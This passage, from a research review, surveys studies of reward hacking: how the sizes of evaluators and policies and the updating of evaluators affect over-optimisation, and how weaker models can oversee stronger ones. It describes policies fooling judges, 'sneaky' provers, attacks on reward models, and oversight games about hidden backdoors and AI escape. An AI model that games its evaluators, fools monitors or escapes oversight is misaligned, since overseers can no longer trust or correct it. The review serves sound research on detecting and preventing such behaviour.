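Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a proxy reward model with 12 million. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was also similar. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. These results suggest that the capacity ratio does not decide the outcome, because if it did, enlarging the policy should do as much harm as shrinking the reward model.

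Gao and colleagues found similar results with the 3-billion-parameter proxy. In that comparison, the larger policy lowers the capacity ratio from 2.5 to 0.5, so the evaluator goes from larger than the policy to smaller. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reached a more worrying result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic response, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

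In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which left its passengers stuck but kept the average speed high because most of the cars were already on the motorway.

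The two results may differ because some exploits are harder for a policy to discover. The smaller networks never found the strategy of parking a car to raise average speed. A language model of any size can produce an overrated answer by chance, and training then reinforces it. Pan and colleagues' rewards were also fixed formulas, so they had no capacity to compare with the policy's. More capable agents did not always do harm. In an aeroplane game that rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more real points.

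More recent work on language models mostly agrees with Gao and colleagues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. A fixed language model, the verifier, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger models served as held-out evaluators. They measured exploitation as the share of criteria newly credited by the verifier that all three evaluators rejected.

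This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The policy's size made much less difference. Against the weak verifier, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Larger verifiers were not reliably better. On medical criteria, a model with 20 billion parameters agreed with the held-out evaluators 90.4% of the time, while one with 30 billion agreed 61.9%. Even training with the strong verifier did not make up for an incomplete list of criteria. When the held-out evaluators applied the list, they preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the list, they preferred the original model on 78.4%, because training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate.

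Two other studies found that larger or more capable models exploit flawed rewards less. In *SpecBench* (2026), nearly all coding agents passed the tests they could see, but stronger ones did better on hidden tests of the same software. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less reward hacking at larger model sizes, though the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the best conditions tested. A capable policy can often do the task properly, so it has less to gain from cheating. These results are consistent with those of Pan and colleagues, whose agents earned more reward by exploiting its flaws than by doing what its designers wanted.

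### Varying both sizes at once

An experiment has to vary the size of both networks to separate the effect of the evaluator's size from that of the capacity ratio. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The evaluators, or judges, were frozen language models that received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the solution was right.

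Wang's main measure, the fooled fraction, is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did before training and 1 if it accepts all of them. A judge that went from accepting 20% of wrong answers to 60% would score 0.5. The table gives the fooled fraction late in training, with the capacity ratio in brackets.

| Judge | 0.5-billion policy | 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.98 (3.1) | 0.97 (1.0) |
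| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.83 (6.6) | 0.80 (2.1) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.82 (6.3) | 0.65 (2.0) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.37 (15.5) | 0.41 (4.9) |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were much harder to fool. Tripling the policy's size made little difference to most judges, and the larger policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge less. The ratio of judge size to policy size is a poor predictor of even which judge will be fooled more. In a comparison Wang had chosen in advance, a ratio of 6.3 gave a fooled fraction of 0.82, while a ratio of 4.9 gave 0.41, because the second pair had the larger judge. The first pair also reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner.

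Wang cautions that 12 combinations of judge and policy are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, was smaller than its policy, and it was not clearly weaker, because it could solve the problems about as well as the policy. Its fooled fraction was 0.98, about the same as for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The fooled fraction also varied with the judge's family. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo against the smaller policy.

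No judge detectably improved a policy's accuracy on held-out problems, even when the judge was 15.5 times the policy's size. When the smaller policy was trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, its held-out accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%. Rewarding the larger policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved. The same reward brought the smaller policy no detectable gain in the same training time.

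The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested a wider range of sizes on creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They trained a gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to label about 22,000 other pairs of human-written stories and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

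During training, a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two stories for each prompt. The frozen judge picked the better one, and the training algorithm made the policy more likely to write stories like it. Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of judge. Answer-only judges gave a verdict immediately and were trained directly on the labels. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning.

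The gold evaluator then compared stories from different runs, and Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means about 76%. The table gives the average of each run's five best ratings.

| Judge | Policy | Capacity ratio | Gold rating | Step of highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
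| Answer-only, 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.5 | 1,645 | 450 |
| Answer-only, 14 billion | 4 billion | 3.5 | 1,630 | 430 |
| Answer-only, 8 billion | 4 billion | 2 | 1,513 | 460 |
| Thinking, 8 billion | 4 billion | 2 | 1,488 | 460 |
| Answer-only, 4 billion | 4 billion | 1 | 1,467 | 420 |
| Thinking, 14 billion | 4 billion | 3.5 | 1,437 | 440 |
| Thinking, 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.5 | 1,402 | about 130 |

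For the 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges kept getting more useful as they grew past the policy's size, with no sign of levelling off near that size. Going from a 4-billion to a 14-billion judge added 163 points, enough for the resulting policy to win about 72% of comparisons with the one trained against the smaller judge. Thinking judges were less consistent, and the 14-billion one did slightly worse than the 8-billion one.

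The highest rating went to a policy twice the size of its judge. When the policy and an answer-only judge shared 12 billion parameters, giving 8 billion to the policy and 4 billion to the judge scored 132 points higher than the reverse. With a thinking judge, giving the larger share to the judge scored 86 points higher. But these ratings measure the finished policy, and a larger policy probably writes better stories before training starts, so its high rating is weak evidence that a small judge trained it well.

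A statistical fit to all 16 combinations gives similar weight to the sizes of the policy and the judge. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size is associated with 176 more points and doubling the judge's size with 136. With thinking judges, the figures are 119 and 116. The fit has six coefficients and only 16 data points, so it summarises these runs but is a poor basis for predicting others.

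### Larger policies that peak earlier

When trained against a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the larger policies began to deteriorate sooner. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their highest gold ratings near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130.

The 4-billion policy's later decline is a clear case of over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By the gold evaluator's standard, the step-320 version would beat the final one about 85% of the time. These gold ratings come from a separate comparison, so they don't share a scale with those in the table.

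The early peak depended on how the judge had learned to judge, as well as on the policy's size. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge had the same capacity ratio of 0.5 but kept improving until step 450. Gao and colleagues also measured the peak by KL divergence, whereas Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, and a policy that changes more per step would peak after fewer steps. The KL records from the story experiments are too heavily processed to check whether this happened.

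A judge that was safe for a small policy may not stay safe for as many training steps with a larger one. Developers need a held-out evaluator to know when to stop, because the training judge's ratings keep rising after the policy's actual quality peaks. Small discriminators similarly missed what held-out ones could detect.

### Why the most accurate judge was not the best trainer

Thinking judges agreed with the gold labels more often than answer-only judges at every size on held-out pairs of human-written stories. But when the judges were used for training, answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 points.

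The same thing happened between versions of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose steadily, from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the version from step 250 trained a better policy than the one from step 300.

An accuracy test counts errors on a fixed set of pairs, but training changes the pairs the judge has to compare. Suppose one judge always prefers a story with a certain stock phrase to one without it, but judges all other pairs correctly. If the phrase is unrelated to quality and appears in only one story in 10% of human-written pairs, this judge errs on 5% of all human-written pairs. A second judge errs at random on 10%. The first judge is more accurate on the test, but all its errors favour the phrase, so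 the policy learns to use it. Once half of the policy's stories contain the phrase, half of all pairs have it in only one story, and the first judge errs on 25%. The second judge still errs on 10%, and its errors tend to cancel out.

Raychev and colleagues make a similar point mathematically. A wrong verdict changes the training update by an amount that depends on the pair, so two judges with equal error rates can push a policy in different directions. They also discarded pairs for which the judge's verdict reversed when the stories swapped places, so each judge influenced which pairs the policy learned from. Raychev and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the thinking judges only for their final verdicts, and that the judges' reasoning may not have held up on the policy's new stories. They did not test any of these explanations.

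Accuracy can still be informative if the test resembles what the judge will face. Wang tested judges on answers the policy gave before training and found that those better at separating right answers from wrong ones usually had lower fooled fractions later (rank correlation −0.69). This measure also ranked three new judges correctly. It failed in one comparison between families, where two judges with nearly the same score had fooled fractions of 0.98 and 0.80.

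### How far to trust the 32-billion reference

The advantage of answer-only judges may be partly due to the evaluator used to measure it. The gold evaluator was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, and all the judges were trained on its labels. It also tolerated obvious repetition. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line.

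Raychev and colleagues had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the answer-only side in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. They call this result inconclusive. It is also well short of the roughly 60 wins that would correspond to the peak leads in gold ratings, which were 135 and 269 points in the two settings tested.

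The check compared the two kinds of judge, not large judges with small ones, so the evidence that judges larger than the policy keep helping depends entirely on the 32-billion-parameter evaluator. That evidence agrees with the results of Gao and colleagues and Wang, who used different tasks and different gold standards. But no human rated any of the policies' stories, and Raychev and colleagues report only one run for each combination.

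### A verifier about half the size of its policy

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, used a verifier that gives no verdicts at all. Their reward is the average log-probability that the verifier assigns to the words of the policy's answer:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ver}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. The policy scores well by writing what the verifier would find unsurprising. (In most of their experiments, Gorbett and Shirazi give each token its own reward instead of using the average.)

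A policy with 0.5 billion parameters was trained with each of eight verifiers. Two much stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained policy. With the best verifiers, the trained policy won 70% of comparisons. With the smallest verifier, which had 270 million parameters and was the only one smaller than the policy, it won about 59%.

That looks like a weak counterexample to the rule that an evaluator must be larger. A verifier with random weights, and so no knowledge of language, still led to a win rate of 55.8%. With 805 test prompts, chance alone could account for a difference of three or four points. The small verifier also had an advantage that its size does not reflect. Its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, while the policy had received no such training, so the verifier may have been passing on that skill more than judging it.

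The reward also favours plausible answers over correct ones. When asked for the capital of Australia, one trained policy correctly named Canberra but wrongly added that it lies on the northern coast and has over 3 million people. Gorbett and Shirazi did not train long enough to find out whether the gains would eventually reverse.

### How much optimisation can preference data support?

A larger reward model still has to learn people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on what any policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the initial policy is at most K:

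$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

The data term follows from a selection problem. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. In the model, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. The other term limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance, however good its information, and it matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed.

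Suppose p is 0.01. With 1,000 comparisons, the gain is at most 2.5 standard deviations, and optimising beyond a KL divergence of about 3 cannot raise that limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.5 standard deviations and the useful KL divergence is about 10. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 80%. Training the policy beyond the useful KL divergence risks over-optimisation and cannot raise the gold reward further.

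The reward model's size does not appear in the bound. If the quality of each answer is independent of the rest, as the derivation assumes, more parameters cannot make up for missing comparisons. Real reward models are less restricted, because a pretrained network can generalize from one answer to similar ones.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The √(log M) curve also fitted the larger proxies best. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they do not show whether the same law holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights.

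Gao and colleagues had already found that the benefit of a larger reward model depends on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. Above that number, larger proxies generally improved faster as data increased. A developer with only a few hundred comparisons should therefore expect to gain more from collecting new comparisons than from using a larger reward model.

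## Does it help to keep training the evaluator alongside the policy?

The reward models and judges in those experiments stayed frozen, so a policy that found a flaw could exploit it for the rest of training. GANs suggest that fixed evaluators fail sooner, because updating the evaluator on the policy's new outputs should remove such flaws as they appear. The few direct comparisons support this, but most of them use an evaluator and a policy of the same size.

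### A discriminator for language models

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, adapted the GAN game to distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and they had only its written answers to work with. The student is the policy. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score. The method, GAD, works as follows:

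1. Developers collect the teacher's answers to about 200,000 prompts.
2. During a warm-up, the student learns to reproduce those answers, and the discriminator learns to score them above the student's own.
3. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the student's higher-scoring answers more likely.
5. The discriminator trains on the student's new answers, again learning to score the teacher's higher. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

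To test whether it matters to keep training the discriminator, Ye and colleagues trained one on the answers of a warmed-up student, then froze it and used it as an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps, a new student trained against it was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher averaged 329 on the main test set. When they trained the discriminator alongside the student, they found no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

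Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, showed that the best discriminator score in this game is the logarithm of the density ratio that a GAN's discriminator estimates, which helps to explain the difference:

$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Here τ(y) is the probability that the teacher gives answer y, and q(y) is how often y appears among the student answers that the discriminator trains on. Suppose the teacher gives a padded answer once in 1,000 times and the student once in 10,000. With the constant set to 0, the padded answer scores log 10, or about 2.3, while an answer that both give equally often scores 0, so training encourages padding. Once padded answers make up half of the student's output, a frozen discriminator still scores them 2.3, but an updated one scores them log(0.001/0.5), or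 about −6.2.

Ye and colleagues also tried discriminators larger than the student. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, where 50 means as good as GPT-4o's own answers.

| Student | Discriminator | Capacity ratio | Main test set | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3 billion | 1 | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion | 7 billion | 2.3 | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 1 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
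| 7 billion | 14 billion | 2 | 50.5 | 49.9 |

They conclude that the two networks must be balanced. Four pairs are weak evidence for that, especially as the 7-billion-parameter students differ by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. A larger discriminator also can't start as a copy of the student, so its initialization changed along with its size. Most importantly, they tested no discriminator smaller than its student, so equal size may have done best only because it was the smallest size they tried.

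Giving either model a head start did lower the student's rating. When the student skipped its warm-up, the discriminator could easily distinguish its answers from the teacher's, and the 7-billion-parameter student's rating on the main test set fell from 50.8 to 49.7. When the discriminator skipped its warm-up instead, the rating fell to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from plain imitation of the teacher.

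### Forgetting and cycling

A discriminator that trains only on the latest answers can forget earlier faults. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that switches from making up facts to refusing to answer. The discriminator then stops receiving examples of made-up facts, and the student can start making up facts again. This resembles the circling in the Dirac-GAN, except that here the evaluator loses something it had learned.

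Their remedy keeps each discriminator batch the same size but fills half of it from a pool of recent comparisons. In tests with students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this raised average ratings by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, depending on the student and on which of three held-out models was the judge. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once in 748 updates, compared with six times under GAD. GAD did worse here than in the original study. In one judge's ratings, it raised the Qwen student's average from 48.1 to 48.7, while plain imitation raised it to 48.2.

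Forgetting had a more severe effect in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), which used a single model as both policy and critic. The critic compares the policy's answer with an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Half of its comparisons normally come from a store of all past answers. Without that store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. The policy seemed to be cycling through a fixed set of tricks, and the critic eventually declared every comparison a tie. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about what the same 1.5-billion-parameter model achieved by imitating expert answers. Even with the store, rewards oscillated in poetry writing.

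How fast the evaluator should learn is less clear. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that one discriminator update per policy update is too few, and uses several. Cai and colleagues varied how the training loss was split between the policy and the critic. On poetry, the middle setting scored highest: the validation score was 66.2 when the policy had a third of the loss, 68.8 with two thirds and 64.0 with four fifths. In *TAD* (2026), a study of robot control, a discriminator updated 100 times per step soon reached about 99.8% accuracy, but the student did not improve. Training the discriminator less did not help either, although several other settings changed at the same time.

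### Prover-verifier games

In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had already trained policies against much smaller evaluators. They wanted solutions that people could check. When they trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, it became accurate, but people found its solutions increasingly hard to follow. Their alternative pairs a large prover, which writes solutions, with a small verifier, which scores them:

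1. The verifier learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from an initial prover and, in later rounds, from earlier trained provers too.
2. The verifier is then frozen while the prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do.
3. Solutions from both roles join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

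Kirchner and colleagues measured the size gap in pretraining compute. If training text grows in proportion to a model's parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute would have about a thirtieth of its parameters.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
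| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar, stable progress across rounds |
| Equal | Accurate provers but poor legibility, and no gain in the verifier's robustness between rounds |

If a bigger evaluator is always better, the failure at equal size is surprising. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. But they chose the mixture of old and new solutions using a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, and acknowledge that poor settings may explain the failures at both extremes.

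To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. Over the rounds with the 1/1,000 verifier, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the initial model's and correct much more often, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Their only human data on equal-sized verifiers come from a pilot study that they consider potentially flawed, partly because the contractors saw the rounds in order and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

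One way to reduce the tax is to let one model solve the problem and to train a second model to rewrite the solution for the verifier. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) did this with 7-billion-parameter solvers and translators and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. In a preliminary trial, legibility improved little with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier. This informal evidence also suggests that the minimum useful size for a verifier is well below the policy's size.

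### Attacking the reward model in advance

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, update the evaluator before the policy starts training. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a separate attacker to find flaws that the policy might later exploit:

1. Developers train two reward models on the same comparisons, presented in different random orders.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker to write answers that the first model scores highly and the second scores very low.
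3. About 1,000 successful attacks join the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better.
4. Developers retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.
5. The hardened reward model is frozen, and policy training begins.

An attacker with 8 billion parameters could fool much larger reward models that lacked this training. Human annotators confirmed that 100% of its attacks worked on a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% on one with 70 billion, and 79% on one with 340 billion, more than 40 times the attacker's size. The largest model gave high scores to answers without punctuation. These results fit the prediction that size alone gives little robustness.

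Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against hardened and ordinary reward models, all with 8 billion parameters. When a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, hardening raised the peak gold reward only slightly but greatly reduced the decline that followed. When they used human comparison data and other language models as judges, policies trained against hardened models stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, enlarging the proxy raised the peak gold reward and delayed it.

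The full process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues did not test whether using the extra 448 hours on a larger reward model would have helped more. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the benefit, since the hardened model scored 84.0 and the ordinary one 83.3. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

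### Where do the new labels come from?

Each update to the evaluator requires a way to identify which new outputs are bad. GAD always treats the teacher's answer as better, which is a mistake once the student surpasses the teacher. Kirchner and colleagues' method requires problems with known answers. Adv-RM relies on disagreement between reward models, so it misses any bad answer that all of them score highly. Among the attacker's answers, more disagreement usually meant lower quality (correlation −0.70), but among ordinary answers the two were almost unrelated (−0.05).

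Human examples can sometimes replace new labels. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on number puzzles with a deliberately flawed checker. They added a discriminator, initially a separate copy of the policy's starting model, that learned to tell the policy's outputs from human ones. Outputs that passed the checker earned a reward equal to the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person had written them, and the rest earned nothing. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with little reward hacking, whereas a policy trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the flaw. Given good examples, a co-trained evaluator the same size as the policy was therefore enough to compensate for a faulty fixed checker.

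Collecting new human preferences may be too slow for some policies. According to *CoRe* (2026), video generators can exploit a fixed reward model within a few hundred updates, so its method keeps refitting the reward model to the generator's current samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) avoids retraining. Instead, a separate language model periodically checks the policy's outputs for signs of reward hacking and adds at most one written penalty at a time. This is cheaper than collecting labels, but it can only penalise tricks that the language model recognises.

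### When both models drift together

Updating the evaluator can also make an error permanent. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the reward model gave flawed answers a score of 2 although their true value was 0. If the people labelling new answers notice the flaw, an update lowers the score and the policy returns to good answers. If they miss it too, each update reinforces the score of 2. The policy then increasingly produces answers the evaluator scores highly while their true value falls, and the training scores don't show the decline.

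The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this outcome as a hidden equilibrium of reward hacking. It concludes that external human preferences remain necessary because the reward signals a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator. Human ratings at the end of training may not be enough to detect drift. Ye and colleagues' annotators usually preferred GAD's students to the alternatives, but the researchers had already selected a version of each student based on its GPT-4o rating and answer length. That selection could have screened out versions that had drifted.

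Correct labels do not fully prevent the problem. Kirchner and colleagues tried another reward that prioritised correctness (or incorrectness, for the sneaky role) over convincing the verifier. The two roles soon developed such different styles that a very small classifier could tell them apart. Since helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, a verifier could do well on its training data by recognising style instead of checking the mathematics. Under this reward, sneaky provers did not consistently take longer to fool the verifier in later rounds.

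### Can updating make up for a smaller evaluator?

Continuing to train the evaluator can help to some extent, at least when the right answers are known. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each of five rounds, for up to 8,000 steps. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack from the second round onwards, while one with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fifth. A few more rounds of training thus partly made up for having a tenth as much compute, although neither verifier faced every possible attack.

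They also ran a version without roles, in which the prover maximised the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF. Over-optimisation generally took longer to appear in later rounds, for verifiers ranging from 1/10,000 of the prover's compute to the same amount. Verifiers with between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's compute gained most from the extra rounds. Updating the evaluator also helps when its size stays the same. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) reports better reasoning when its 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator trains alongside the policy than when it stays fixed.

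GANs give a reason to expect only limited help from continued training. Adlam and colleagues trained 8-channel discriminators at every step, but generators still fooled them, perhaps because a small network can learn to detect one fault only by forgetting another. Storing old examples should reduce forgetting, but it can't help an evaluator that is too small to represent all the faults at once.

For tasks without known answers, none of these studies varies both the evaluator's size and how often it is updated. The missing experiment would compare a small, regularly updated reward model with a large frozen one at the same total cost, including human labels, and use held-out human judgments to decide which produced the better policy.

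## How far can a weaker judge oversee a stronger system?

Most of the comparisons so far measured evaluators and policies by parameters or training compute. To find out whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a developer has to measure ability directly, including ability at oversight.

### Oversight as a rated game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two players. The Guard, usually the weaker model, tries to keep its opponent in check, and the opponent tries to defeat the oversight. They had many pairs of language models play each other and gave every model two ratings per game, one for each role. These are Elo ratings, so the difference between two of them determines the chance of winning:

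$$\Pr[\text{Guard wins}] = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{Guard}})/400}}$$

If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins 1/(1 + 10) of the time, or about 9%. A gap of 800 points leaves the Guard with a 1% chance.

These ratings measure skill at a single game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then modelled skill in a game, E, as a piecewise-linear function of general ability, g:

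$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play sensibly, so small gains in ability don't improve its play. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game that the models played by writing programs.

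The slope α determines how much a gap in general ability matters. Suppose a Guard is evenly matched with an opponent of equal general ability, and then faces one whose general ability is 400 points higher. If the opponent's slope is 0.5, its rating in the game is 200 points higher and the Guard wins 24% of the time. If the slope is 2, the rating is 800 points higher and the Guard wins 1% of the time.

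### Crossing a gap in several steps

A developer can cross a large capability gap in small steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose that both players gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, and that a Guard leads by L points in the game when its opponent has the same general ability. If n equal steps cover a total gap of Δ points in general ability, the chance of success is

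$$\Pr[\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}] = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n \,-\, L)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | No lead | Lead of 400 | Lead of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

Nested oversight can extend an advantage that overseers already have, but it can't create one. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when overseers have no advantage, since extra steps only add opportunities to fail. When overseers do have an advantage, smaller steps make each contest easier for them, but beyond some number, adding more steps does more harm than good.

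The calculation treats the steps as independent. If an overseer misses a flaw and the next overseer inherits it, several steps could fail together, and the true chance of success could be much lower.

### Why do the four games differ so much?

Engels and colleagues fitted these curves to four games that imitate oversight problems. They then estimated how often nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

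| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one hidden opponent among six players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden malicious function in a program | Opponents improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
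| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | Guards improve, opponents stay roughly level | 9.4% |

The last two figures are close to the 9% from the Elo formula, but only by coincidence. That 9% assumes a single step and a 400-point gap in the game's own ratings.

Much of Debate's apparent advantage over the other three games comes from its rules. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing. In the other games, a Guard playing at random almost never wins.

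The slopes explain only some of the remaining differences. Wargames has the lowest rate, even though greater general ability helps the Guard and hardly helps its opponent. Presumably the weaker Guards start at too low a level for the favourable slope to compensate. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight tasks that give the Guard both a higher starting level and a steeper slope.

All four estimates also extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. The extrapolation may be too pessimistic for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest opponents barely won half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger opponents won more often because more of their programs met the game's requirements, not because the programs were harder to recognise as malicious. That advantage should level off once nearly all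 the programs work, but the fitted line keeps rising. However, Engels and colleagues note that real attacks on software can be far more complex than those in the game.

### Weak judges with an opposing expert

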